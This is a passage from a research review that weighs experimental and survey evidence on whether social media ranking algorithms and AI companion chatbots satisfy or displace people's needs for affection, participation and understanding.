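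The trial by Cachia and colleagues doesn't fit as well. It may have found a benefit because it ran longer, because its comparison group had no activity, or because a wellness app does something that a general-purpose companion does not. A trial that assigned students to the wellness app, a companion such as Replika or a daily journal could distinguish between these explanations.

Most of these studies paid volunteers to talk to a chatbot they had not sought out, often on a set schedule and sometimes on set topics. Someone who downloads a companion because she is desperate for company may become more attached than these volunteers, gain more relief or lose more. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social ties, but their sample represented the general public and would have included few people with no ties at all.

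None of the trials lasted longer than six weeks. Surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follow users for about a year, but they can't assign anyone to use a chatbot. The trials also didn't set out to recruit people like the housebound woman of eighty-eight who has outlived her friends. For her, the relevant comparison may be between using a chatbot and doing nothing. People felt less lonely after fifteen minutes with a chatbot, whereas those who spent the time alone felt lonelier.

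## Social media feeds: a model of engagement and the experiments

A feed that learns from people's behaviour can give them more of something they would rather have less of. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may have been hoping he would move it. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could refill it with less worry.

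The company in the model has no interest in profit and wants only to make its users happy. But it can see only what they do, not how much they benefit from it, so it can make them worse off by misreading their behaviour.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals, goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once the app is open, though, the reflective self can stop only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

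Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one.

After the reflective self has had enough, every further item costs W and gives nothing back. On average, a session works out as follows:

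items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the items the user wants, and the terms with p cover those she views after she has had enough.

Here is an example with invented numbers, using the woman who watches cooking clips during the hour when she used to paint. A clip is worth 3 units to her while she is interested, and painting for the same length of time is worth 1. After each clip there is an 80% chance that she wants another, so she wants five on average (1 ÷ 0.2). Each is worth 2 units more to her than painting, which makes 10 in all. Now suppose the company finds clips that are harder to stop watching but no better.

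| Moreishness (p) | Clips she watches | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When p is 0.8, she watches four extra clips (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and loses four units of painting. When p reaches 0.92, a session would leave her worse off than painting, so her reflective self stops opening the app. Until then, the company sees only growing success. In this example, the feed that holds her longest reduces her net value to zero, the same as if she never opened it.

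### When longer sessions are a good sign

Time and value rise together if the company finds clips that interest her for longer without being more moreish. If p stays at zero and she wants nine clips rather than five, she watches nine and gets 18 units of value. In the table, she also watched nine clips when p was 0.8, but got only 6 units. Both sessions are the same length, so the company can't use session length to tell them apart.

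A change often makes clips both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, as a funnier presenter might. If the value of a clip rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, her viewing keeps going up but her net value peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, so some moreishness is worth having in this case.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. A longer span can leave users worse off even when they aren't impulsive. For example, a man who wants to fix a dripping tap might learn how from two short clips worth 6 units each, for a net value of 10, or from a drawn-out series of five worth 2 each, for a net value of 5. The series gets more engagement because it takes him longer to learn the repair.

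They also find that engagement is a fairly safe guide when no item is very moreish and all items are worth roughly the same. If p never exceeded 0.1 and every clip were worth between 2.9 and 3.1 units, the woman could lose at most about 1.3 units from having clips chosen for engagement, in a session whose best length was five clips. A feed that mixes friends' photographs, news and provocations is unlikely to be so uniform.

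A company could learn more by asking its users. If they report getting more value from longer sessions up to a point and less beyond it, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they stayed. However, eliminating unwanted time would be a poor goal, because it would also be met if people never opened the app.

In Max-Neef's terms, the model describes an inhibiting satisfier, since the unwanted clips take time from painting. It can't describe a pseudo-satisfier, because it assumes the reflective self is never wrong about what an item is worth. Under the model, the woman's brother would count as satisfied even though his clips misinformed him about a war.

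### What users say they want to see

The model would matter little if feeds chose what people would choose on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter (now X) did this. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets picked by the platform's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which set each came from.

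Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were much angrier (0.75), and the selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, then, it increased use by showing people tweets they said they wanted less, which is close to what the model predicts. The complaint is weaker for other tweets, since the algorithm did a little better than showing the latest posts.

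Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore suit people better and still give them a one-sided picture. The researchers could avoid this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, and they note that a real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

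### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Feeds keep learning from what people watch, so even an attempt to reduce use can produce data that helps them increase it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

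The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of users in the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the effect on those who saw one because of the campaign was much larger, nearly doubling their late-night use. Eight weeks later, the campaign group was still using the app 3.6% more at night, although the platform had long since stopped promoting the clips.

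Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they would watch it. The reminders produced new data, and the system then recommended more games, anime and sport. Over the following eight weeks, the share of videos about books fell by 2.4% and the share about current affairs by 1.3%. These are small changes to small categories, but they show that reminders meant to help people sleep also changed what they saw about the world.

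The paper describes the result as a better match between content and users' preferences, which were inferred from what people watched, including at 3 a.m. In the chip-eating model, such behaviour may reflect only an impulse. The experiment measured use but not sleep or satisfaction, so its results don't show whether people were glad they had stayed up.

### Quitting a platform or changing its ranking

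Experiments in which people leave Facebook can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because participants also lose everything else on the platform, including family photos, school notices and advertisements. To test the algorithm, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only which posts they see, or in what order.

In the best-known quitting experiment, described in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger one from the 2020 presidential election, in which the comparison group quit for only a week.

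Two recent trials changed how feeds rank posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to X's algorithm or to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to replace the ranking on three platforms with one of five alternatives. Two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. The remaining two added political posts that defied party stereotypes or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

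| Trial | What changed | Period | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 election | Facebook switched off | autumn 2018 | about 1,700 | four weeks |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | Facebook or Instagram switched off | autumn 2020 | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | six weeks |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | summer 2023 | 4,965 | seven weeks |
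| Stray and colleagues | new ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X | autumn and winter 2024–25 | 9,386 | up to six months |

All four trials changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Someone who quits Facebook alone misses the invitations her friends still post there. If the whole group quit, they would presumably invite each other another way. Likewise, changing the ranking for a few thousand people gives nobody a reason to write different posts.

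### Affection: what people did with the time

Quitting Facebook in 2018 freed an hour a day for the average participant. Participants reported spending more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They also spent less time on other social media. Their mood and satisfaction with life improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. Allcott and colleagues estimated that this was 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy.

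The 2020 experiment found smaller gains. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.04 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Facebook's effect seemed to come from people over 35, and Instagram's from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

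They also had better evidence of where the time went, because some participants let them track their phones. These participants moved most of their Facebook time and all of their Instagram time to other apps. Allcott and colleagues therefore expect little or no change in offline time among those who left Instagram, and a moderate change at most among those who left Facebook. People in 2018 may have spent fewer extra hours with friends than they reported. Habits may also have changed since then, and the pandemic made it harder to go out more in the autumn of 2020.

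People who left Facebook felt slightly better on average, though we would expect them to feel worse if it had been meeting a large part of their need for affection. The 2018 trial also found little evidence that Facebook was better for people who commented on friends' pictures and posts than for those who only scrolled, although commenting is closer to the exchange that affection involves.

But these people still valued Facebook. Half of them wanted at least $100 to give it up for four weeks. After the four weeks, about 80% agreed that leaving had been good for them, and several weeks later they were using the mobile app 22% less than the comparison group. Yet the amount they wanted for another four weeks fell by at most 14%. They may have asked for that much out of habit, or they may have put a sensible price on news of, say, a sister in another country. A general index of mood could easily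 miss the loss of that one contact.

Changing the ranking had no detectable effect on well-being, either in seven weeks on X or in up to six months across three platforms. The small benefit of quitting may therefore come from leaving the platform rather than from escaping its algorithm. X is also an unlikely source of affection. In both of its feeds, more than 95% of posts came from accounts that Gauthier and colleagues classed as news, activism, entertainment or official bodies. Friends therefore supplied very little of what users saw, unless the software classed them as entertainment accounts.

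On this evidence, Facebook and Instagram resemble commercial television. People who quit Facebook spent part of the freed time watching television, which suggests that they had used Facebook largely for leisure and that it had taken some time away from being with others. For some users, then, the feed is an inhibiting satisfier of leisure, though it seems to inhibit affection only modestly. For someone who opens Facebook to see how her cousins are doing, it may also be a partial satisfier of affection, though we can't tell from mood scores whether she is closer to them or only feels closer.

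### Participation: following politics and taking part

Leaving Facebook in 2018 made people less likely to say that they followed political news or news about the president. But it had no detectable effect on whether they voted, according to official records, or on whether they clicked on links in emails that invited them to support political causes.

Voting and clicking a link are narrow measures. They don't cover going to a meeting, proposing something or doing a share of the work, which are closer to what the matrix lists under participation. Someone who quit Facebook might have lost touch with a tenants' group and still voted.

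The ranking trials give a better picture of what people do on the platforms. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants saw 196 million items and wrote 1.2 million posts and comments, or about one for every 160 items. They may also have liked or shared much of what they saw, but most of the time they were reading or watching rather than writing.

X's algorithm made people more active. Users who switched to it from the chronological feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on engagement and were less likely to cut back on X during the seven weeks. The algorithm also showed them posts with more comments. The median was 56, compared with 3 in the chronological feed. A person who adds the fifty-seventh comment to a post is probably less likely to get an answer than one who adds the fourth, even though the algorithm's measure of engagement counts both comments as replies.

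A chronological feed may distribute attention more fairly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to one and found that people engaged less overall but spread their engagement more evenly among the accounts they already followed. Such a feed would suit a small local campaign better than one dominated by a few popular accounts. However, this result comes from a simulation that included only accounts users had already retweeted.

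Switching to X's algorithm also led people to follow more conservative activists. This could lead a user who agrees with them to take part in politics, for example by going to a meeting she hears about from them. It could also replace taking part, if reading and reposting leave her feeling that she has done enough. The experiment recorded whom people followed and what they thought, and these results fit either possibility.

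Ranking may affect how willing people are to deal with others. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings, and across them participants' trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was small, but co-operation depends on trust, and the gain came from changing the feed rather than leaving it.

Feeds could plausibly be pseudo-satisfiers of participation, but this is largely untested because these trials didn't measure whether users felt they had a say. The results also don't show that feeds are inhibiting satisfiers, since people who quit did not become noticeably more active. For most people, a feed seems to be a weak but real means of participating. It lets them express opinions, which the matrix includes, but requires very little of the other things the matrix lists under participation. The woman arguing online about the planned road has participated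 to some degree, but whether her council hears her argument depends on what she and her neighbours do next.

### Understanding: news knowledge

The strongest result in favour of feeds comes from the 2018 experiment. People who left Facebook spent 15% less time on news and did not make up for it elsewhere. They did worse on factual questions about recent events, and their overall score for news knowledge fell by 0.19 standard deviations, twice the size of the improvement in their mood. Facebook had therefore given people some real knowledge as well as a sense of being informed.

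That may be less true now. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook has since made news less visible, and its owner, Meta, has reduced political content in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Someone who quits today would therefore miss less news. People who stay off for longer than four weeks may also find other sources of news.

On X, news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a higher share of posts from political activists (27%, up from 22%) and of entertainment (52%, up from 42%). Someone who opens X to find out what is happening therefore sees less professional reporting in the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues can't say whether users ended up knowing less, because they measured opinions rather than knowledge.

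One of the alternatives Stray and colleagues tested filled up to 15% of the feed with news matched to the user's interests. To their surprise, it did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news. Participants may have scrolled past the added stories or already known them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones.

### Understanding: false beliefs and polarisation

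The evidence on false beliefs is weaker. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) explains in theory how ranking by popularity can fuel misinformation as an algorithm and its users respond to each other. However, Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy material. If so, removing it would change little for them. Quitting Facebook in 2018 did not significantly reduce the partisan gap in beliefs about current events.

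Quitting Facebook brought people's views on policy closer together. The overall index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. For comparison, another such index had risen by 0.38 between 1996 and 2018. People who quit also became less well informed, so it is hard to say whether they understood politics better. Their views may have become milder simply because they followed politics less and knew less about it.

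Dislike of the other party's supporters, which researchers call affective polarisation, is harder to reduce. It did not fall significantly in 2018, and switching X's algorithm on or off made no difference to it. Reordering posts to reduce it works slightly better. The five alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues narrowed it by 2.1 points in ten days by ranking hostile political posts lower.

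These gains came with little loss of engagement. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the new ranking added news or challenged stereotypes, so some people may enjoy a feed less if it helps them understand their opponents.

That isn't inevitable. In a two-month trial described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced the toxic material that users saw without spoiling their enjoyment. Platforms may still be reluctant to copy this feed, because toxic posts attract engagement. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) discusses this effect in its account of another browser-extension experiment.

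### Understanding: opinions that outlast the algorithm

Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed made people more conservative in their policy priorities and their views of current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents.

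Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one for seven weeks did not change people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and people who follow an account keep seeing its posts in a chronological feed. People who started on the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in other ways, since choosing it took some effort and only 24% of participants had done so before the trial.

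This asymmetry changes how to interpret earlier results. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta moved people on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. If an algorithm influences people mainly when they first start using it, switching it off years later will have little effect, so the result is weaker evidence than many assumed that the algorithm had little influence. The evidence for the asymmetry comes from X in 2023, and the platform has since rebuilt its ranking around Grok.

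The experiment shows that the company's ranking, which most users had never chosen, affected which problems they thought mattered. A change of opinion isn't in itself a loss of understanding, since people can be persuaded by good arguments. But the matrix lists critical conscience among the satisfiers of understanding, and it is harder for people to be critical of a selection when they can't see what was left out.

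How well a feed meets the need for understanding therefore depends on the platform and the year. Facebook in 2018 was a partial satisfier, because people who left it knew less. X in 2023 showed its users less journalism and more activism, which could make it a pseudo-satisfier for someone who relied on it to follow events and felt well informed.

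## What users report, once and over a year

Surveys and interviews can reach people the experiments missed, such as those who sought out a companion chatbot themselves and have used it for years. But researchers mostly have to rely on what these users report, and users would report being satisfied whether the chatbot had met their need or was only a pseudo-satisfier.

Users can answer some questions more reliably than others. A user may misjudge whether they have the affection they need, but they probably know whether they saw a friend last week. Complaints are also informative, because someone with a false sense of satisfaction has little to complain about. Researchers can also check how the same people are doing months later.

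### How many people use companions, and how they rate them

Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, published by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about media. Of these teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day. ChatGPT counted if a teenager used it as a companion, but Robb later wondered whether some had also counted ordinary chatbot use, according to Education Week (2025). Only 33% said they used companions for social purposes, such as practising conversation (18%), emotional support (12%), friendship (9%) or romance and flirting (8%).

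Most teenagers did not report the satisfaction that a pseudo-satisfier would produce. 67% found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with real friends, 21% found them about as satisfying and 10% found them more satisfying. Robb and Mann give these as percentages of all 1,060 teenagers, although 28% had never used a companion. If the 31% who found companions at least as satisfying as friends were all users, they would make up 43% of users.

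Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and 6% spent less. This shows that few had replaced their friends altogether, but companions could still have taken time away from friends. A boy who used to spend twenty hours a week with his friends, and now spends twelve with them and four with a chatbot, would be among the 80%. A third of users had at some point discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person.

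Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 about AI of every kind. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 9% of all the AI users, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. But only 5% of the children surveyed would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever felt lonely.

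Children who used AI daily were also more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time (54%) than those who used it less than once a month or never (33%). But the survey counted homework help and search summaries as AI use. Older children use AI more, and they may be lonelier for other reasons. Common Sense Media also cautions that one survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children use more AI.

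Between 26% and 30% of adults in four English-speaking countries had used a chatbot socially in any given four-month period, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so fewer would have had what they'd call a companion. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

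### What people say in interviews

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Many valued a companion most when they could not reach anyone else, or did not want to. One had worries too repetitive to keep taking to friends. Another had recently divorced and spoke to more than a hundred people a day at work, but missed deeper conversation. A researcher who counted only hours spent with people would have missed that need.

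Their use changed in different ways. One participant created a character to help with a new job in health care, began chatting to her about other things and eventually called her a friend. Another had married and now only checked on a companion occasionally, comparing it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". A third used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after learning to do this alone. That person seems to have gained some lasting understanding, but a company that judged its product by engagement would have counted the deletion as a lost customer.

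Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had a romance with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, which provided some check on their memories. Most thought the relationship had done them good overall, though several also described serious downsides.

One woman gave up evening calls with her friends during her exams and spent the nights texting her companion instead. When she started college, she felt that its pep talks had given her the confidence to approach people, and she made many good friends. A researcher would have recorded displacement during her exams but might have called the companion a synergic satisfier a few months later.

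Another woman said her companion had taught her to be more patient when people lashed out at her. But she also found it harder to comfort others after so much one-sided validation. If she is right about both, the relationship improved one part of her capacity for affection and weakened another.

Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, and five went back. One of the five, who could not stay away for more than a few days, compared it to taking drugs. She also said she could accept a marriage without love because she had already had an ideal relationship with her companion. Gough's warning about people who lower their desires to fit what they can get may apply to her. She expects less from a future husband, so she may report being satisfied even if her chance of being loved has shrunk.

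One man stopped taking anxiety medication and left therapy after his companion chatbot helped him manage stress. He considered this a success, and he may have been right, but his self-report is especially hard to interpret because nobody else assessed how he was doing. Chen and Hiniker point out that patients and therapists should usually make such decisions together.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that chatbots can help people deal with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated.

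*Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026), an essay for the research institute Data & Society, describes a man called Trevor who jokes that he pays twenty dollars a month for a "diet girlfriend". Ye argues that companion chatbots offer comfort in the moment but can't sustain people. In her view, the advantages users describe also show what is missing, because a companion that never judges users also never challenges them, and their needs don't really matter to a companion they can't burden.

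The snack comparison suggests something milder than a pseudo-satisfier, since a snack does contain some food. Trevor also doesn't think a chatbot can replace a person, so he lacks the false sense of satisfaction that defines a pseudo-satisfier. Ariel, another of Ye's interviewees, compares ChatGPT to junk food that manufacturers design to make people want more. A person could want more in this way without having any illusions about what the chatbot provides.

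These interviews can't show how common the experiences are. Eom and Renner recruited participants from Reddit forums for people with AI companions, and Chen and Hiniker also recruited largely through online communities. People who tried a companion for a week and forgot about it rarely join such groups, and those ashamed of having one may not volunteer for an interview.

### Feeling connected and staying lonely

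Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who talked to chatbots for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Sahandi and Banks used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers about how useful and enriching they found the chatbot, how in tune with it they felt, how far they saw it as part of themselves and whether they thought it could feel.

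They then compared the groups on relatedness, the counterpart to affection, and on loneliness over the past two weeks. They measured relatedness by asking how the chatbot affected people's sense of closeness and care. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness | Belief that the chatbot can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 | 3.94 |
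| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 | 3.36 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 | 3.43 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 | 1.69 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 | 1.13 |

The type of relationship accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet people's immediate relational needs without necessarily resolving their disconnection from others.

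This looks like the pattern a pseudo-satisfier would produce, but there are other explanations. The researchers formed the groups partly by how in tune with the chatbot people felt, so the groups would be expected to differ in closeness. The relatedness questions were about the chatbot's influence, whereas the loneliness questions were about life in general. Having one good human friend might likewise explain only a small part of how lonely people are.

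The most attached users were also the least lonely, the opposite of what we would expect if attachment to a chatbot usually made people lonelier. But the survey took place only once, so the reason may be that people who were already less lonely enjoyed their chatbots more.

In every group, the average belief that the chatbot could feel was at or below the midpoint of the scale. Most users who felt close to a chatbot were therefore not firmly convinced that it had feelings, and the same was true of the heavy users in *She's Like a Person but Better*. If their satisfaction is false, it is usually not because they wrongly believe the chatbot loves them.

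In 2011, the psychologists Kennon Sheldon, Neetu Abad and Christian Hinsch reported in *A Two-Process View of Facebook Use and Relatedness Need-Satisfaction* that people who used Facebook more felt both more connected to others and more disconnected from them. The researchers measured the two feelings separately, so a person could score high on both. For example, a student can enjoy chatting with old school friends and still feel left out at university.

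They proposed that feeling disconnected drives people to use Facebook, and feeling connected is the reward. When they had people stay off Facebook for 48 hours, feelings of connection fell, but feelings of disconnection did not change on average. The people who did feel more disconnected used Facebook more afterwards. Facebook apparently supplied some connection without removing the disconnection that brought people to it.

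On this view, Facebook was at least a partial satisfier of affection, because people lost something when they stopped using it. But it could also keep attracting lonely people without making them less disconnected. At the time, Facebook consisted largely of friends' posts, so the finding may not carry over to a feed of mostly strangers' videos.

### People with little other company

The best evidence of a serious benefit comes from students who used Replika. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 of them for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), and 3%, or about 30 people, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. De Freitas cites the result as evidence that companions can be a safe haven for people in distress.

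These reports deserve more weight than a high rating after a pleasant chat, because the students described a specific danger they believed they had escaped. If even one in ten of them was right, the chatbot helped save three lives and so served the need for protection, though it may have left the need for affection unmet.

Still, the students were judging what would have happened without Replika, which nobody can observe. Some might have called a friend or a helpline, and some suicidal thoughts pass on their own. The survey had no comparison group. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, and was less likely to reach people who had left the app because it made them feel worse. The 3% is a reason to take the benefit seriously, but it doesn't show how many lives companions save on balance.

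Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The chatbots may be bad for isolated people, or isolated people may look for emotional support when they are already doing badly.

Elizabeth Dunn, the psychologist who led the trial with first-year students, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else but shouldn't replace better food. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may be more at risk of withdrawing further.

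Such people are hard to recruit for research. The students in the Replika survey were lonelier than most students but still reported a good deal of social support. The housebound 88-year-old woman is unlikely to be on a Reddit forum or a paid survey site. To learn whether a chatbot would help her, researchers would probably have to visit people like her at home and follow them for months.

### A year with Character.AI

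For *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them completed a second survey. All the participants had been using the platform for more than a month when they joined the study, and half for more than a year, so the study shows how established users fared rather than what happens when someone starts.

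The researchers measured use in three ways. Interaction intensity was how much time people spent with chatbots and how much a part of their routine the chatbots had become. Companionship use was how much people treated chatbots as companions, and self-disclosure was how openly they confided in them. The researchers measured well-being by averaging six answers about satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

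Use tended to persist and to become more personal. People whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher at the start had, on average, an intensity 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later, after accounting for things such as age and relationship status. By then they also used chatbots more for companionship (a coefficient of 0.32) and confided in them more (0.28). But 108 of the 439, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots.

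Heavy chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The coefficient was −0.03, which could easily be due to chance. But people who were still using chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for how they had felt at the first.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to displacement. They found that people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They multiplied the two coefficients to estimate how much of the link ran through time with people. For interaction intensity, the calculation is roughly:

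−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

| Use at the second survey | Link with time spent with people | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These numbers are small. The last two columns for interaction intensity add up to −0.08. Judging by how widely people's answers varied, one standard deviation more use corresponds to well-being about a tenth of a point lower on the seven-point scale. Time spent with people accounts for only about 0.03 points of that.

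The figures also don't support the claim that lost time with people explains most of the link, because the links through time with people make up only a quarter to three-tenths of the total. Zhang and colleagues rely on the remaining links not being statistically significant, but a larger study might well find that they are real.

A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. They can therefore compare heavy users with light users, who had more of it, but can't tell whether anyone had less than the year before. The question also counted conversations with colleagues and classmates. Someone who lost his job would see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for chatbots, even if the chatbots had no effect on him.

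About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Those who did complete it had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who did not, and they were more likely to be single.

This makes simple comparisons misleading. The average score for belonging to one's community was 4.50 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who had been less happy to begin with. The researchers adjusted their main results using estimates of how likely each person was to return. This corrects for measured differences, such as age, but not for unmeasured ones. If people whose lives had improved were more likely to give up both Character.AI and paid surveys, the results would make heavy use look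 worse than it was.

### Whether loneliness or the chatbot comes first

To find out whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first, researchers need to measure both more than twice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Most of them did not use chatbots socially at any given time, so they were much closer to the general public than the Character.AI users were.

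They measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, one question | yes | yes |
| Social connection, a broader scale | yes | no clear effect |

The first column is unsurprising, since people look for company when they lack it. It also means that one-off surveys link chatbots to loneliness partly because lonely people choose chatbots. The second column matters more for classifying the product. If a single conversation makes people feel better but chatbot use leaves them more isolated four months later, the chatbot is close to a pseudo-satisfier that also reduces the chance of meeting the need.

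Dunn thinks the two measures differ because social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, and she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change that in a few months. This is plausible, but one question is also a cruder measure than a whole scale. Folk and Dunn had not planned these analyses in advance, and they urge caution about strong conclusions.

Even when use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose a woman falls out with her sister in March, starts talking to a chatbot in April and feels more isolated in August because the rest of the family has taken the sister's side. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as break-ups and moving house to reduce this problem, but no questionnaire could list everything that might make someone lonely.

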